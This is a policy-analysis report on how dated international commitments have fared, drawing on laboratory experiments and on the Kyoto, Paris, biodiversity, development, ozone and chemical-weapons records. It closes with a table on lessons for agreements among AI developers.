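Both kinds of committee let emissions rise by about 8 percent by 2030 and left their cuts for later. Some delay makes sense, because replacing power stations takes decades. But one would also expect delay when the people making a promise won't be around when the cuts are due. The committees with individual targets also declared a common global goal, but their own pledges fell well short of it.

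### When nobody knows where the danger starts

People cooperate much better when they know exactly how much they must do to avoid a disaster. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 300 students in groups of ten. Each player had 10 cheap and 10 expensive chips, and each contributed chip paid everyone €0.05. Some groups knew that everyone would lose €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A third set of groups had no threshold.

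| | No threshold | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proposed target | 116 | 152 | 166 |
| Average contribution | 49 | 151 | 77 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 33% | 98% | 18% |

Eight of the ten groups with a known threshold avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of ten groups gave so little that the loss was certain, and the tenth reduced the risk by only 7 percent. The groups with an uncertain threshold had proposed the highest targets of all. If a group knows that it needs exactly 150 chips, a player who holds back may cause the loss, but under an uncertain threshold, holding back one chip only slightly raises the risk, so each player is tempted to leave the extra chip to someone else. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and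 reports the same pattern across the literature.

A precise date or capability threshold in an AI agreement wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. The students with a known threshold cooperated because missing it would cost them €15. If negotiators pick a number only for convenience, everyone knows that nothing in particular happens just beyond it. The number may still help people see who has broken a promise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about where the danger begins.

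### Trade measures as enforcement

Countries could punish free riders by putting tariffs on their exports. In theory this can turn a public goods problem into a coordination problem, where each country wants to join if enough others do. But a country that imposes tariffs early may face retaliation while too few others follow.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, let players vote on whether to link trade to contributions to a public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. In another, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Players attempted the link more often in the single-vote version, but then coordinated less reliably. Requiring a large enough majority left players better off overall, especially when trade was worth little relative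 to the public good. A threat of trade sanctions may therefore work better if it takes effect only once enough countries have signed.

### Deadlines

None of the experiments so far compared a dated promise with an undated one. The best-known laboratory evidence on deadlines comes from bargaining. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) examined several experiments in which anonymous pairs had a few minutes to divide a prize and got nothing if they failed to agree. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds, and some pairs ran out of time. Changing the players' information or the prizes affected the terms of the deals more than their timing.

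This fits the theory that negotiators hold out until waiting becomes dangerous. It is evidence only about final deadlines, because the computer ended the talks and nobody could ask for an extension. A late rush also doesn't mean that more time would have helped. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, more than half the attempts to agree on a list failed within the three minutes. When asked afterwards whether they had needed more time, 62.5 percent of players chose 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 7.

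Ariely and Wertenbroch, in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), let one class of professionals at MIT choose binding due dates for three papers, with a grade penalty for lateness. The students could have made everything due on the last day without penalty, yet most chose earlier dates. Another class, whose instructor set evenly spaced deadlines, got better grades than they did. In a second study, students proofread three texts over three weeks. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with only a final deadline did worst.

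Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), many students again wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but having deadlines did not make them more likely to finish. Wanting a deadline is therefore weak evidence that it will help. These studies also concern people who struggle to do what they want to do, which is a different problem from a government's reluctance to regulate.

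Gallier and Sturm's data offer a hint about how cooperation changes near a final date. Under free choice, cooperation fell during each five-period game and usually recovered when the next one began. In the first game, for example, it fell from 57 to 38 percent, then returned to 54 percent at the start of the second. It was lowest, at 17 percent, in the last period of the last game. This is consistent with the theory that people cooperate more when another round is coming, although the players may also have been learning from experience.

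### From students to governments and companies

Most of the players were students, and the stakes were small: Gallier and Sturm's participants earned an average of €9.50 for about an hour. An AI company deciding whether to delay a model may be risking billions, and its managers answer to investors. A laboratory result such as "contributions doubled" is therefore a poor guide to how much a real agreement would achieve. Comparisons between rules should be more likely to hold outside the laboratory, at least where the reason for the difference also exists there. One such reason is the fear of being exploited, which governments and companies have as much cause to feel as students do.

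Most of the individual pledges in Hofmann and colleagues' mock conferences were close to those the real countries had made. But the student delegates had studied those countries' positions and were supposed to represent them faithfully, so the resemblance shows only that they did so well.

The games also leave out some of the hardest parts of keeping a dated promise. A player who makes a pledge is still there when it falls due an hour later and pays for it personally, so none of these experiments tests what happens when a leader sets a target for a successor. Players can usually see exactly what everyone has contributed, while real climate pledges, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, come in different units and are hard to compare. The players' options also stay the same, whereas an AI developer may be able to do things by the deadline that nobody foresaw when the promise was made.

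These experiments used groups of two to ten, so the cooperation they found is more relevant to an agreement among the few leading AI companies than to a treaty with nearly two hundred parties.

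## What happened when climate, biodiversity and development targets fell due

Official bodies have published final results for promises about greenhouse gases, money, wildlife and poverty. The results range from full compliance to a case in which governments fully met none of twenty targets.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission limits for industrialised countries. Together, these countries were to emit at least 5 percent less than in 1990. Japan and Canada accepted cuts of 6 percent, Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. Each limit applied to the average of five years, 2008 to 2012, so a single cold winter or recession could not decide the result.

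A country over its limit could buy spare allowances from another country, or credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. If it was still over, it had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, and it lost the right to sell allowances.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) added up the final figures, which were not available until the end of 2015, and found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, had emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with purchases. As a group, the 36 beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but about 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air". This was the slack that Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had because their limits were based on their 1990 emissions, before their economies collapsed.

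The perfect score also leaves out the countries most likely to fail. The United States signed but never ratified. Canada was emitting far more than its limit when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying in would cost about C$14 billion in credits. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the five years ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

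The purchases are good evidence that the commitment changed what some governments did, since they had little other reason to buy Kyoto credits. How much this helped the climate is less clear, because some of the allowances on sale were "hot air", surplus that didn't come from cutting emissions. The Protocol also set no limits for developing countries, where emissions were growing fastest. Global emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2016, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest executive summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

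Japan and Russia refused new emissions limits for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating that period took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### A hundred billion dollars by 2020

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the official count. It recorded $83.3 billion for 2020, $89.6 billion for 2021 and $115.9 billion for 2022, so the donors met the target two years late. They fell about $27 billion short over 2020 and 2021, and no rule required them to make it up.

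The promise was collective and gave no country a share of its own, so when the total fell short, each donor could blame the others. The text also didn't define what counted toward the total. The OECD counts a loan at its full value, although the borrower has to pay it back. Oxfam counted only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift and discounted projects with little to do with climate. It put the true figure for 2022 at no more than $35 billion, against the $100 billion promised.

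### How the Paris ratchet works

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledge and review, in a cycle that is supposed to make the pledges stronger over time:

1. A country writes a national climate pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution". The others have no vote on it.
2. It files the pledge nine to twelve months before that year's climate conference, so that the UN has time to add all the pledges up.
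3. Every two years it reports its emissions and its progress, and outside experts check the report.
4. Every five years, all the parties assess how far their combined efforts fall short of the Agreement's goals. They finished the first of these "global stocktakes" in December 2023.
5. Two years after a stocktake, each country files its next pledge. The Agreement states that this "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the country's highest possible ambition.

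The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to file pledges and reports and to take measures aimed at meeting their pledges, but it doesn't require them to succeed. The stocktake covers collective progress and doesn't grade individual countries. A committee looks into missing pledges and reports, but the Agreement doesn't allow it to punish countries.

Under the Paris Agreement, nobody can reject a new pledge for being too weak. Each country explains for itself why its new pledge is an advance, and chooses the units and baseline year for measuring it. In Gallier and Sturm's experiments, by contrast, the software prevented anyone from lowering a contribution.

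Governments can satisfy a rule like this by promising less than they expect to do. In a thread on UNEP's 2026 report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that countries on track for their pledges typically have unambitious targets, much weaker than current trends would deliver. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) corrects for such targets by using current policies instead of the pledge wherever the pledge would allow more emissions than those policies are expected to produce. The ratchet effect would lead to weak targets, but a government that never wanted to do much would also set them, so we can't tell the two apart from the pattern alone.

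### The pledges due in February 2025

Climate pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but 95 percent of countries missed the deadline and only about ten met it, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. By September 2025, 64 parties had filed or announced their 2035 pledges, and a year later about two thirds of all countries had filed. In the previous round, 75 parties had filed new or updated pledges by the end of 2020.

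The new pledges haven't changed the outlook much. If countries fully carry them out, emissions will be 11 to 15 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025. UNEP calculates that emissions would have to fall by 45 percent to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a period above it. Its October 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

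A year earlier, UNEP's range with the pledges was 2.3 to 2.5°C. The rise since then doesn't mean that countries weakened their pledges by that much. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had already warned that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 would cancel about 0.1°C of progress, and that some of the improvement it reported came from changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for the 2030 and 2035 targets was 2.6°C both before and after the new round.

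In 2026 UNEP also changed the 1.5°C scenario it measures pledges against. The old scenario assumed that deep emissions cuts had started in 2020. The new one starts them in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it comes down again. The pledges for 2035 fall 25 billion tonnes short of the old scenario and 16 billion tonnes short of the new one. UNEP had a good reason for the change, because the old path is no longer possible, and it published both numbers. But anyone who compares only the headline gap from year to year could mistake the switch to an easier scenario for progress.

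### Biodiversity targets for 2010 and 2020

In 2002 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity promised "a significant reduction of the current rate of biodiversity loss" by 2010. They did not define "significant", and they had no good measurement of the current rate. The Convention's own assessment in 2010, the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, concluded that governments had missed the target. It listed 21 more detailed sub-targets and found none that the world had definitely achieved.

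Later that year, the parties met in Japan's Aichi prefecture and adopted twenty new targets, most of them for 2020. Some were precise, such as the one that called for countries to conserve 17 percent of land and inland waters and 10 percent of coastal and marine areas. Others were nearly as vague as before, such as the first, which called for people to be "aware of the values of biodiversity".

The fifth *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, published in September 2020, scored the results. The world had fully achieved none of the twenty targets and partly achieved six. The assessors also split the targets into 60 elements:

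| Result | Elements |
|---|---|
| Achieved | 7 |
| Progress, but not achieved | 38 |
| No progress, or movement in the wrong direction | 13 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Of the six partly achieved targets, four covered bringing a treaty on genetic resources into force, writing national plans, sharing knowledge and raising money, and the other two covered invasive species and protected areas. Governments can do most of these things by deciding to. They did worse where success depended on farmers, fishing fleets and consumers, as with pollution, overfishing and habitat loss.

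Protected areas did grow between 2000 and 2020, from about 10 to at least 15 percent of land and from about 3 to at least 7 percent of sea. The same target also required these areas to be well managed and located in the places that matter most for wildlife. Progress on those requirements was harder to measure, and slower where anyone measured it.

### The biodiversity framework for 2030

Governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022 to succeed the Aichi targets. It has 23 targets for 2030, including protecting 30 percent of land and sea. Governments tried to avoid some earlier mistakes by agreeing on common indicators, a schedule of national reports and two global reviews.

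National biodiversity plans were due by October 2024. A year later, only 28 percent of countries had published one, according to Eco-Business' *Just 28% of countries have released nature pledges*, and more than half of the published plans did not commit to the 30 percent goal. By October 2026, nearly 60 percent of countries had a plan. Reporting went better, with the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) receiving a record number of national reports by the February 2026 deadline, eight months before the first review.

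The Convention's secretariat scored all 23 targets for that review. Half of each overall score comes from governments' own assessments of their progress, and half from indicators. These are some of the results in a July 2026 draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026):

| Target | National targets on track or achieved | Parties reporting some data | Overall score (0 to 1) |
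|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce climate impacts on biodiversity | 43% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Protect 30 percent of land and sea | 50% | 65% | 0.38 |
| Halt extinctions | 36% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Reform harmful subsidies | 26% | 37% | 0.17 |
| Raise money for biodiversity | 33% | 68% | 0.13 |

Fewer than a fifth of countries supplied any data for the target with the highest score. The scorecard's colours for the separate measures also need careful interpretation, because they rank the targets against each other. No target had more than 50 percent of its national targets on track, so 43 percent was enough for green.

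Two of the targets also had milestones for 2025. Governments were to identify their harmful subsidies, but the secretariat found that they had not. Developed countries were to provide at least $20 billion a year for nature in developing countries. Data for 2024 and 2025 were incomplete, so the July draft reported only that they had "likely" missed this milestone. By October, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) was reporting that they had missed it.

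When the parties met in Yerevan that month, they noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 goals unless they sped up, and urged each other to do so. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that they also adopted a list of priorities called the Yerevan Pathway, and that donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding. The second review is set for the conference after next, which on the usual two-year schedule would take place in 2030, when the targets are due.

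### Development goals for 2015 and 2030

The Millennium Development Goals grew out of a declaration that world leaders signed in 2000. Most had a deadline of 2015 and measured progress from 1990. The UN's final report, *The Millennium Development Goals Report 2015*, gives these results, mostly for developing regions:

| Target | Starting level | Final level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the share of people in extreme poverty | 47% | 14% | Met by 2010 |
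| Halve the share of people without an improved water source (world) | 24% | 9% | Met by 2010 |
| Halve the share of people who are undernourished | 23.3% | 12.9% | Narrowly missed |
| Cut the death rate of under-fives by two thirds (world) | 90 per 1,000 births | 43 | Missed |
| Cut the maternal death rate by three quarters (world) | 380 per 100,000 births | 210 in 2013 | Missed |
| Get every child through primary school | 83% enrolled in 2000 | 91% | Missed |

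Much of the reduction in poverty came from China, where the rate fell from 61 percent in 1990 to 4 percent in 2015. China's economic reforms began more than twenty years before leaders signed the declaration. The result also includes ten years of progress made before the goals existed, because it was measured from 1990.

The Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015, are much broader, with 17 goals and 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, the United Nations (2026) found 36 percent "on track or making moderate progress", 49 percent moving too slowly and 15 percent worse than in 2015. News reports often shorten the first category to "on track", which overstates progress. The SDG Transformation Center's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), which uses its own indicators and definitions, puts 16.5 percent of targets on track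 and projects that the world will achieve none of the 17 goals by 2030.

Both counts give every target equal weight, regardless of what is at stake. Nearly a billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water since 2015, and new HIV infections fell by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024, according to Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026). Maternal mortality is still nearly three times the 2030 target.

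### Why governments missed the targets

Vague wording caused the most problems for the 2010 biodiversity target and the climate finance goal, where people still disagree about what the promise was. But better wording is not enough, because governments also missed the Aichi targets for protected areas and the Millennium target for child deaths, which had clear numbers.

Someone also has to be responsible for meeting a global target. The Kyoto treaty itself gave each country a limit. The Aichi targets left governments to set their own national targets, and by 2020 only about half of the parties had set ones in line with the global targets. Under the 2030 framework, almost 90 percent of parties have set national targets, which cover on average 22 of the 23 global ones. But these often cover only the easier part of a global target. Many countries have promised incentives that help nature, while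 far fewer have promised to cut subsidies that harm it.

Governments most often cite a lack of money, staff and technology. Many poor countries surely do lack these, and the UN reports a record decline in development aid. But a lack of resources can't explain why governments failed to identify their harmful subsidies, since drawing up a list costs little and cutting the subsidies would save money. A better explanation may be that environment ministries usually sign these promises while other ministries control the budgets. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026), the targets furthest behind include those on business, consumption, subsidies and finance, which all need action from outside environment ministries.

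The biodiversity review's list of barriers does not include the lack of any penalty for missing a target. The reviewers had little room to add it, because the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had decided that reviews must be "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive" and that countries "may" take the results into account. The evidence also comes mainly from the governments under review, which have a strong incentive to report a shortage of funds before a shortage of effort. *A Critical Year for Nature* (2026), a paper written ahead of the Yerevan conference, called for an independent body to track what governments do.

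Kyoto is the only case here with a penalty, and every country that remained bound by its limits complied, some by buying credits. But the limits were easy for the former communist countries to meet, and Canada could avoid the penalty by withdrawing, so the record doesn't show that a penalty would get countries to meet a harder target.

### What came after each deadline

| Promise | Result | What came next |
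|---|---|---|
| Kyoto emission limits, 2008–2012 | Met by the countries that stayed | A second period with fewer countries, then the Paris pledges |
| $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 | Reached in 2022 | The same goal until 2025, then at least $300 billion a year by 2035 |
| Slower biodiversity loss by 2010 | Missed | Twenty targets, mostly for 2020 |
| Aichi targets for 2020 | None fully met | 23 targets for 2030 |
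| Millennium Development Goals for 2015 | Some met | 17 broader goals for 2030 |
| New Paris pledges by February 2025 | 95 percent late | Late filing, without a penalty |
| $20 billion a year for nature by 2025 | Missed | Talks about who else should pay |

Governments usually respond to a missed target by setting a later and often larger one. They failed to conserve 10 percent of the sea by 2020, then promised to conserve 30 percent by 2030. The Aichi targets expired at the end of 2020, but the pandemic and slow talks delayed agreement on replacements for almost two years.

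Sometimes nothing happens when a deadline passes. Several targets in the Sustainable Development Goals were due in 2020, including one on preventing the extinction of threatened species. The text of the goals stayed the same after that date.

Harstad argued that countries have a reason to comply near the end of a period if another round is coming. They have that reason only if failing in this round leaves them worse off in the next. In the biodiversity talks, the next round came whether or not anyone had complied, and a government that had missed its old targets could join the new ones on the same terms as everyone else. Replacing a target also makes it harder to question governments about the old one. The final data often arrive two or three years after the deadline, when ministers are already talking about the next target.

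### Whether a missed target can still help

A target can arguably do good even when it is missed. The world missed the child mortality goal, but the death rate still fell by more than half. A goal of cutting it by, say, a third could have been met with far more children dying. Ambitious goals may also attract money and give campaigners something to hold a government to. Since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP's projections of warming have fallen from a range of 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

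But other things changed in those years. Solar panels and wind turbines spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected. The Agreement may have contributed by convincing investors that demand would last, or the technology may have been getting cheaper anyway. Child deaths also fell faster after 2000 than in the 1990s, just as new funds for vaccines and malaria treatment were starting work. The goals may have helped raise that money, but donors may also have had the same concerns before the goals existed.

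A scorecard measures only compliance, so a country can raise its score by promising less, as the Paris pledges suggest some have done. For the same reason, the many misses in the biodiversity record may only mean that the targets were hard, and don't prove that they were useless.

The 2026 biodiversity assessment acknowledges this limit, stating that not all the observed changes can be attributed to action taken since 2022 and that it is too early to detect any effect of the framework on nature.

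## Deadlines written into treaties: ozone-depleting substances and chemical weapons

Two older treaties set dates that were legally binding on each member. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members have phased out nearly all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required its members to destroy their stockpiles by 2007. The two largest possessors missed both that deadline and its extension, but later finished destroying their stockpiles.

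### How the ozone schedule tightened

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, developed countries agreed to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve both by 1998. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could measure it at factories and ports without tracking every refrigerator.

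The halving would happen unless two thirds of the parties present, representing two thirds of all parties' consumption, voted against it.

The parties soon replaced these limits with complete phase-outs and added more substances:

| Substance | Typical use | First limit for developed countries | Final phase-out, developed countries | Final phase-out, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigeration, sprays, foam | Halve by 1998 | 1996 | 2010 |
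| Halons | Fire extinguishers | Freeze from 1992 | 1994 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvents | End by 2000 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal | End by 2005 | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigating soil | Freeze from 1995 | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Replacing CFCs | End by 2030 | 2020, except some servicing | 2030, except some servicing |

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure let the parties move this fast. A change to a treaty normally binds only the countries that ratify it, but when the parties tighten the limits on a substance already on the protocol's list, the new limits bind all of them. The current clause, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes, requires six months' notice of a proposal and every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An earlier version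 required the two thirds to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave the biggest users more power to block a change.

The parties made their first adjustments in London in June 1990, and these took effect the following March. The next set, agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992, was binding on all parties by September 1993. Adding a new substance is slower because it takes an amendment that each country has to ratify. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in 2016, and 25 of them had still not ratified it in July 2026.

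The parties base adjustments on assessments that expert panels prepare at least every four years. Separate panels cover the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel has included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, who could tell the negotiators which substitutes worked. This let governments start with a modest promise and strengthen it as they learned more, which makes it easier to commit early. Unlike under the Paris ratchet, no government could decide for itself what counted as progress.

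### Getting countries to join and dealing with those that fell behind

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to meet the original controls. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out until then, joined in 1991 and 1992.

The fund still matters for the newer deadlines. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but the treaty's technology panel had estimated that $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion was needed, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector*.

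Countries that stayed out of the Protocol could also lose trade. Parties had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with them, and later stopped importing some products that contained those chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it followed the same limits. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of link between trade and treaty membership in the laboratory. Once most major markets had joined, a country that exported refrigerators had a strong reason to join too. Every country has now ratified the Protocol, but it's hard to separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the fund.

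Exemptions let important uses continue past the phase-out dates. A government could request an essential-use exemption if a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. The test for methyl bromide was looser and took market disruption into account. For 2005, the year its phase-out was due, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 baseline. These exemptions shrank over the following decade, so the deadline reduced methyl bromide use gradually instead of ending it at once.

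A country that misses a limit comes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which usually works out a plan with new dates. Countries can report themselves, as Russia did in 1995 when it said it would miss the 1996 phase-out. The other parties restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to its progress, and donors paid to close its CFC factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

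### Compliance and the ozone layer

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers slowly because the gases last for decades. If current policies continue, the layer should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

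The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's success. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. One of the scientists involved estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their 2000 peak. The treaty doesn't account for all of that difference, since some cuts would have happened anyway. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

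Companies are still allowed to make these chemicals as feedstocks, raw materials that they convert into something else. Negotiators left feedstocks out because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found these assumptions badly wrong. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). A country can contribute to this delay while meeting every date in the table. The parties put off a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (IISD, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

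### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 was mainly used to make foam. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing it for such uses, and governments' reports showed almost no production. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. The team could not explain the slowdown by leaks from old refrigerators and buildings alone. It estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

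CFC-11 was more concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere than expected, and samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

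Self-reporting had missed the violation, and independent measurement caught it only after about five years. The stations happened to be downwind of the factories, and large parts of the world have no such coverage. In November 2026 the parties discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to run them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that two months earlier the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing. There is also an unexplained gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

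### Chemical weapons: two missed deadlines and a finished job

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their stockpiles. Members had to destroy 1 percent within three years, 20 percent within five and 45 percent within seven. A member that had difficulty meeting the final deadline could get an extension of up to five years, to 29 April 2012 at the latest.

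Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, together more than 90 percent of the world's declared total. Both countries used the whole extension, and when it ended in April 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60 percent.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected some countries to miss the deadline, so in December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let destruction continue under closer supervision. Each late country had to give a planned completion date, report its progress regularly and accept visits from other members. Russia finished in September 2017. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Convention, confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with nerve agent, in Kentucky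 on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons more than eleven years after the final treaty deadline, yet Israel National News reported that it had met its commitment, because its revised deadline was 30 September 2023. An observer who checks only the latest deadline can miss a long delay.

### Why the effort survived

Part of the answer is that members had also agreed to a permanent ban on possessing chemical weapons, so a country that still had some in May 2012 still had to destroy them. The Aichi biodiversity targets, by contrast, expired at their deadline.

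The United States and Russia also mostly wanted to get rid of these weapons, which were old, dangerous to store and of little military use. In 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect, Congress ordered most of the American stockpile to be destroyed by 1994. So the treaty was not the only reason the weapons were destroyed. The United States was late largely because the work was hard and because people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incineration, which led Congress to require other methods. Russia was short of money, and the United States and other countries helped to pay for its destruction plants.

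Inspectors made it easier for other members to tolerate the delay. They checked stockpiles against each country's declaration and stayed at the destruction plants while these were operating, so other governments knew how much was left and could see it shrinking. Without inspectors, a country that said it needed five more years might have looked like it had decided to keep its weapons, and others might have kept theirs. According to a Pentagon official, the inspectors' work marked the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

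The destruction record covers only declared stockpiles. Some states are believed to hold secret reserves, as The Journal notes, and *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as outside the Convention. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had never declared such an agent. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at short notice, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years.

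Under both treaties, members responded to missed deadlines with new dates and closer supervision rather than harsh penalties. They did this when Russia missed its CFC deadline, and again when Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. Making the commitments legally binding helped mainly because the duty continued after the deadline passed and the other members had a right to demand a plan.

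### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that ozone is a poor model for anything else because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and a ban on cheap CFCs created a market for more expensive replacements that small competitors would struggle to make.

But many of the substitutes weren't ready in 1987. Chemists knew of candidates, but companies had little reason to test them or build factories while CFCs were cheaper and legal. DuPont cut back its research around 1980, when American regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986, with regulation likely again, the company said substitutes could be available in about five years if there was enough incentive to develop them. Electronics companies had called CFC-113 indispensable for cleaning circuit boards, then found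 that they could use water-based cleaners or avoid cleaning altogether. This history supports the theory of time inconsistency, since firms invested once they believed the future limits would hold, but it doesn't show how much of the research the dates caused.

A phase-out schedule doesn't guarantee a substitute for every use. More than thirty years after developed countries stopped making halons, aircraft still carry halon 1301 to fight fires because no effective alternative exists. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, turned out to be potent greenhouse gases and needed their own phase-down. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

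### How much could carry over to AI

| Feature | Could it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment without ratification | Well | An unforeseen capability may not be on the list |
| Regular expert assessments | Well, if more frequent | Many of the best-informed experts work for developers |
| Trade limits on non-parties | Partly, through chips and cloud computing | The main suppliers must join |
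| Extra years for some countries | Poorly for dangerous systems | One system can cause harm everywhere |
| Fund for poorer countries | Well, for testing and oversight | It does little to persuade a leading developer |
| Exemptions | Partly | A developer can call almost any use essential |
| On-site inspection | Partly | Inspectors can't confirm that no copies exist |

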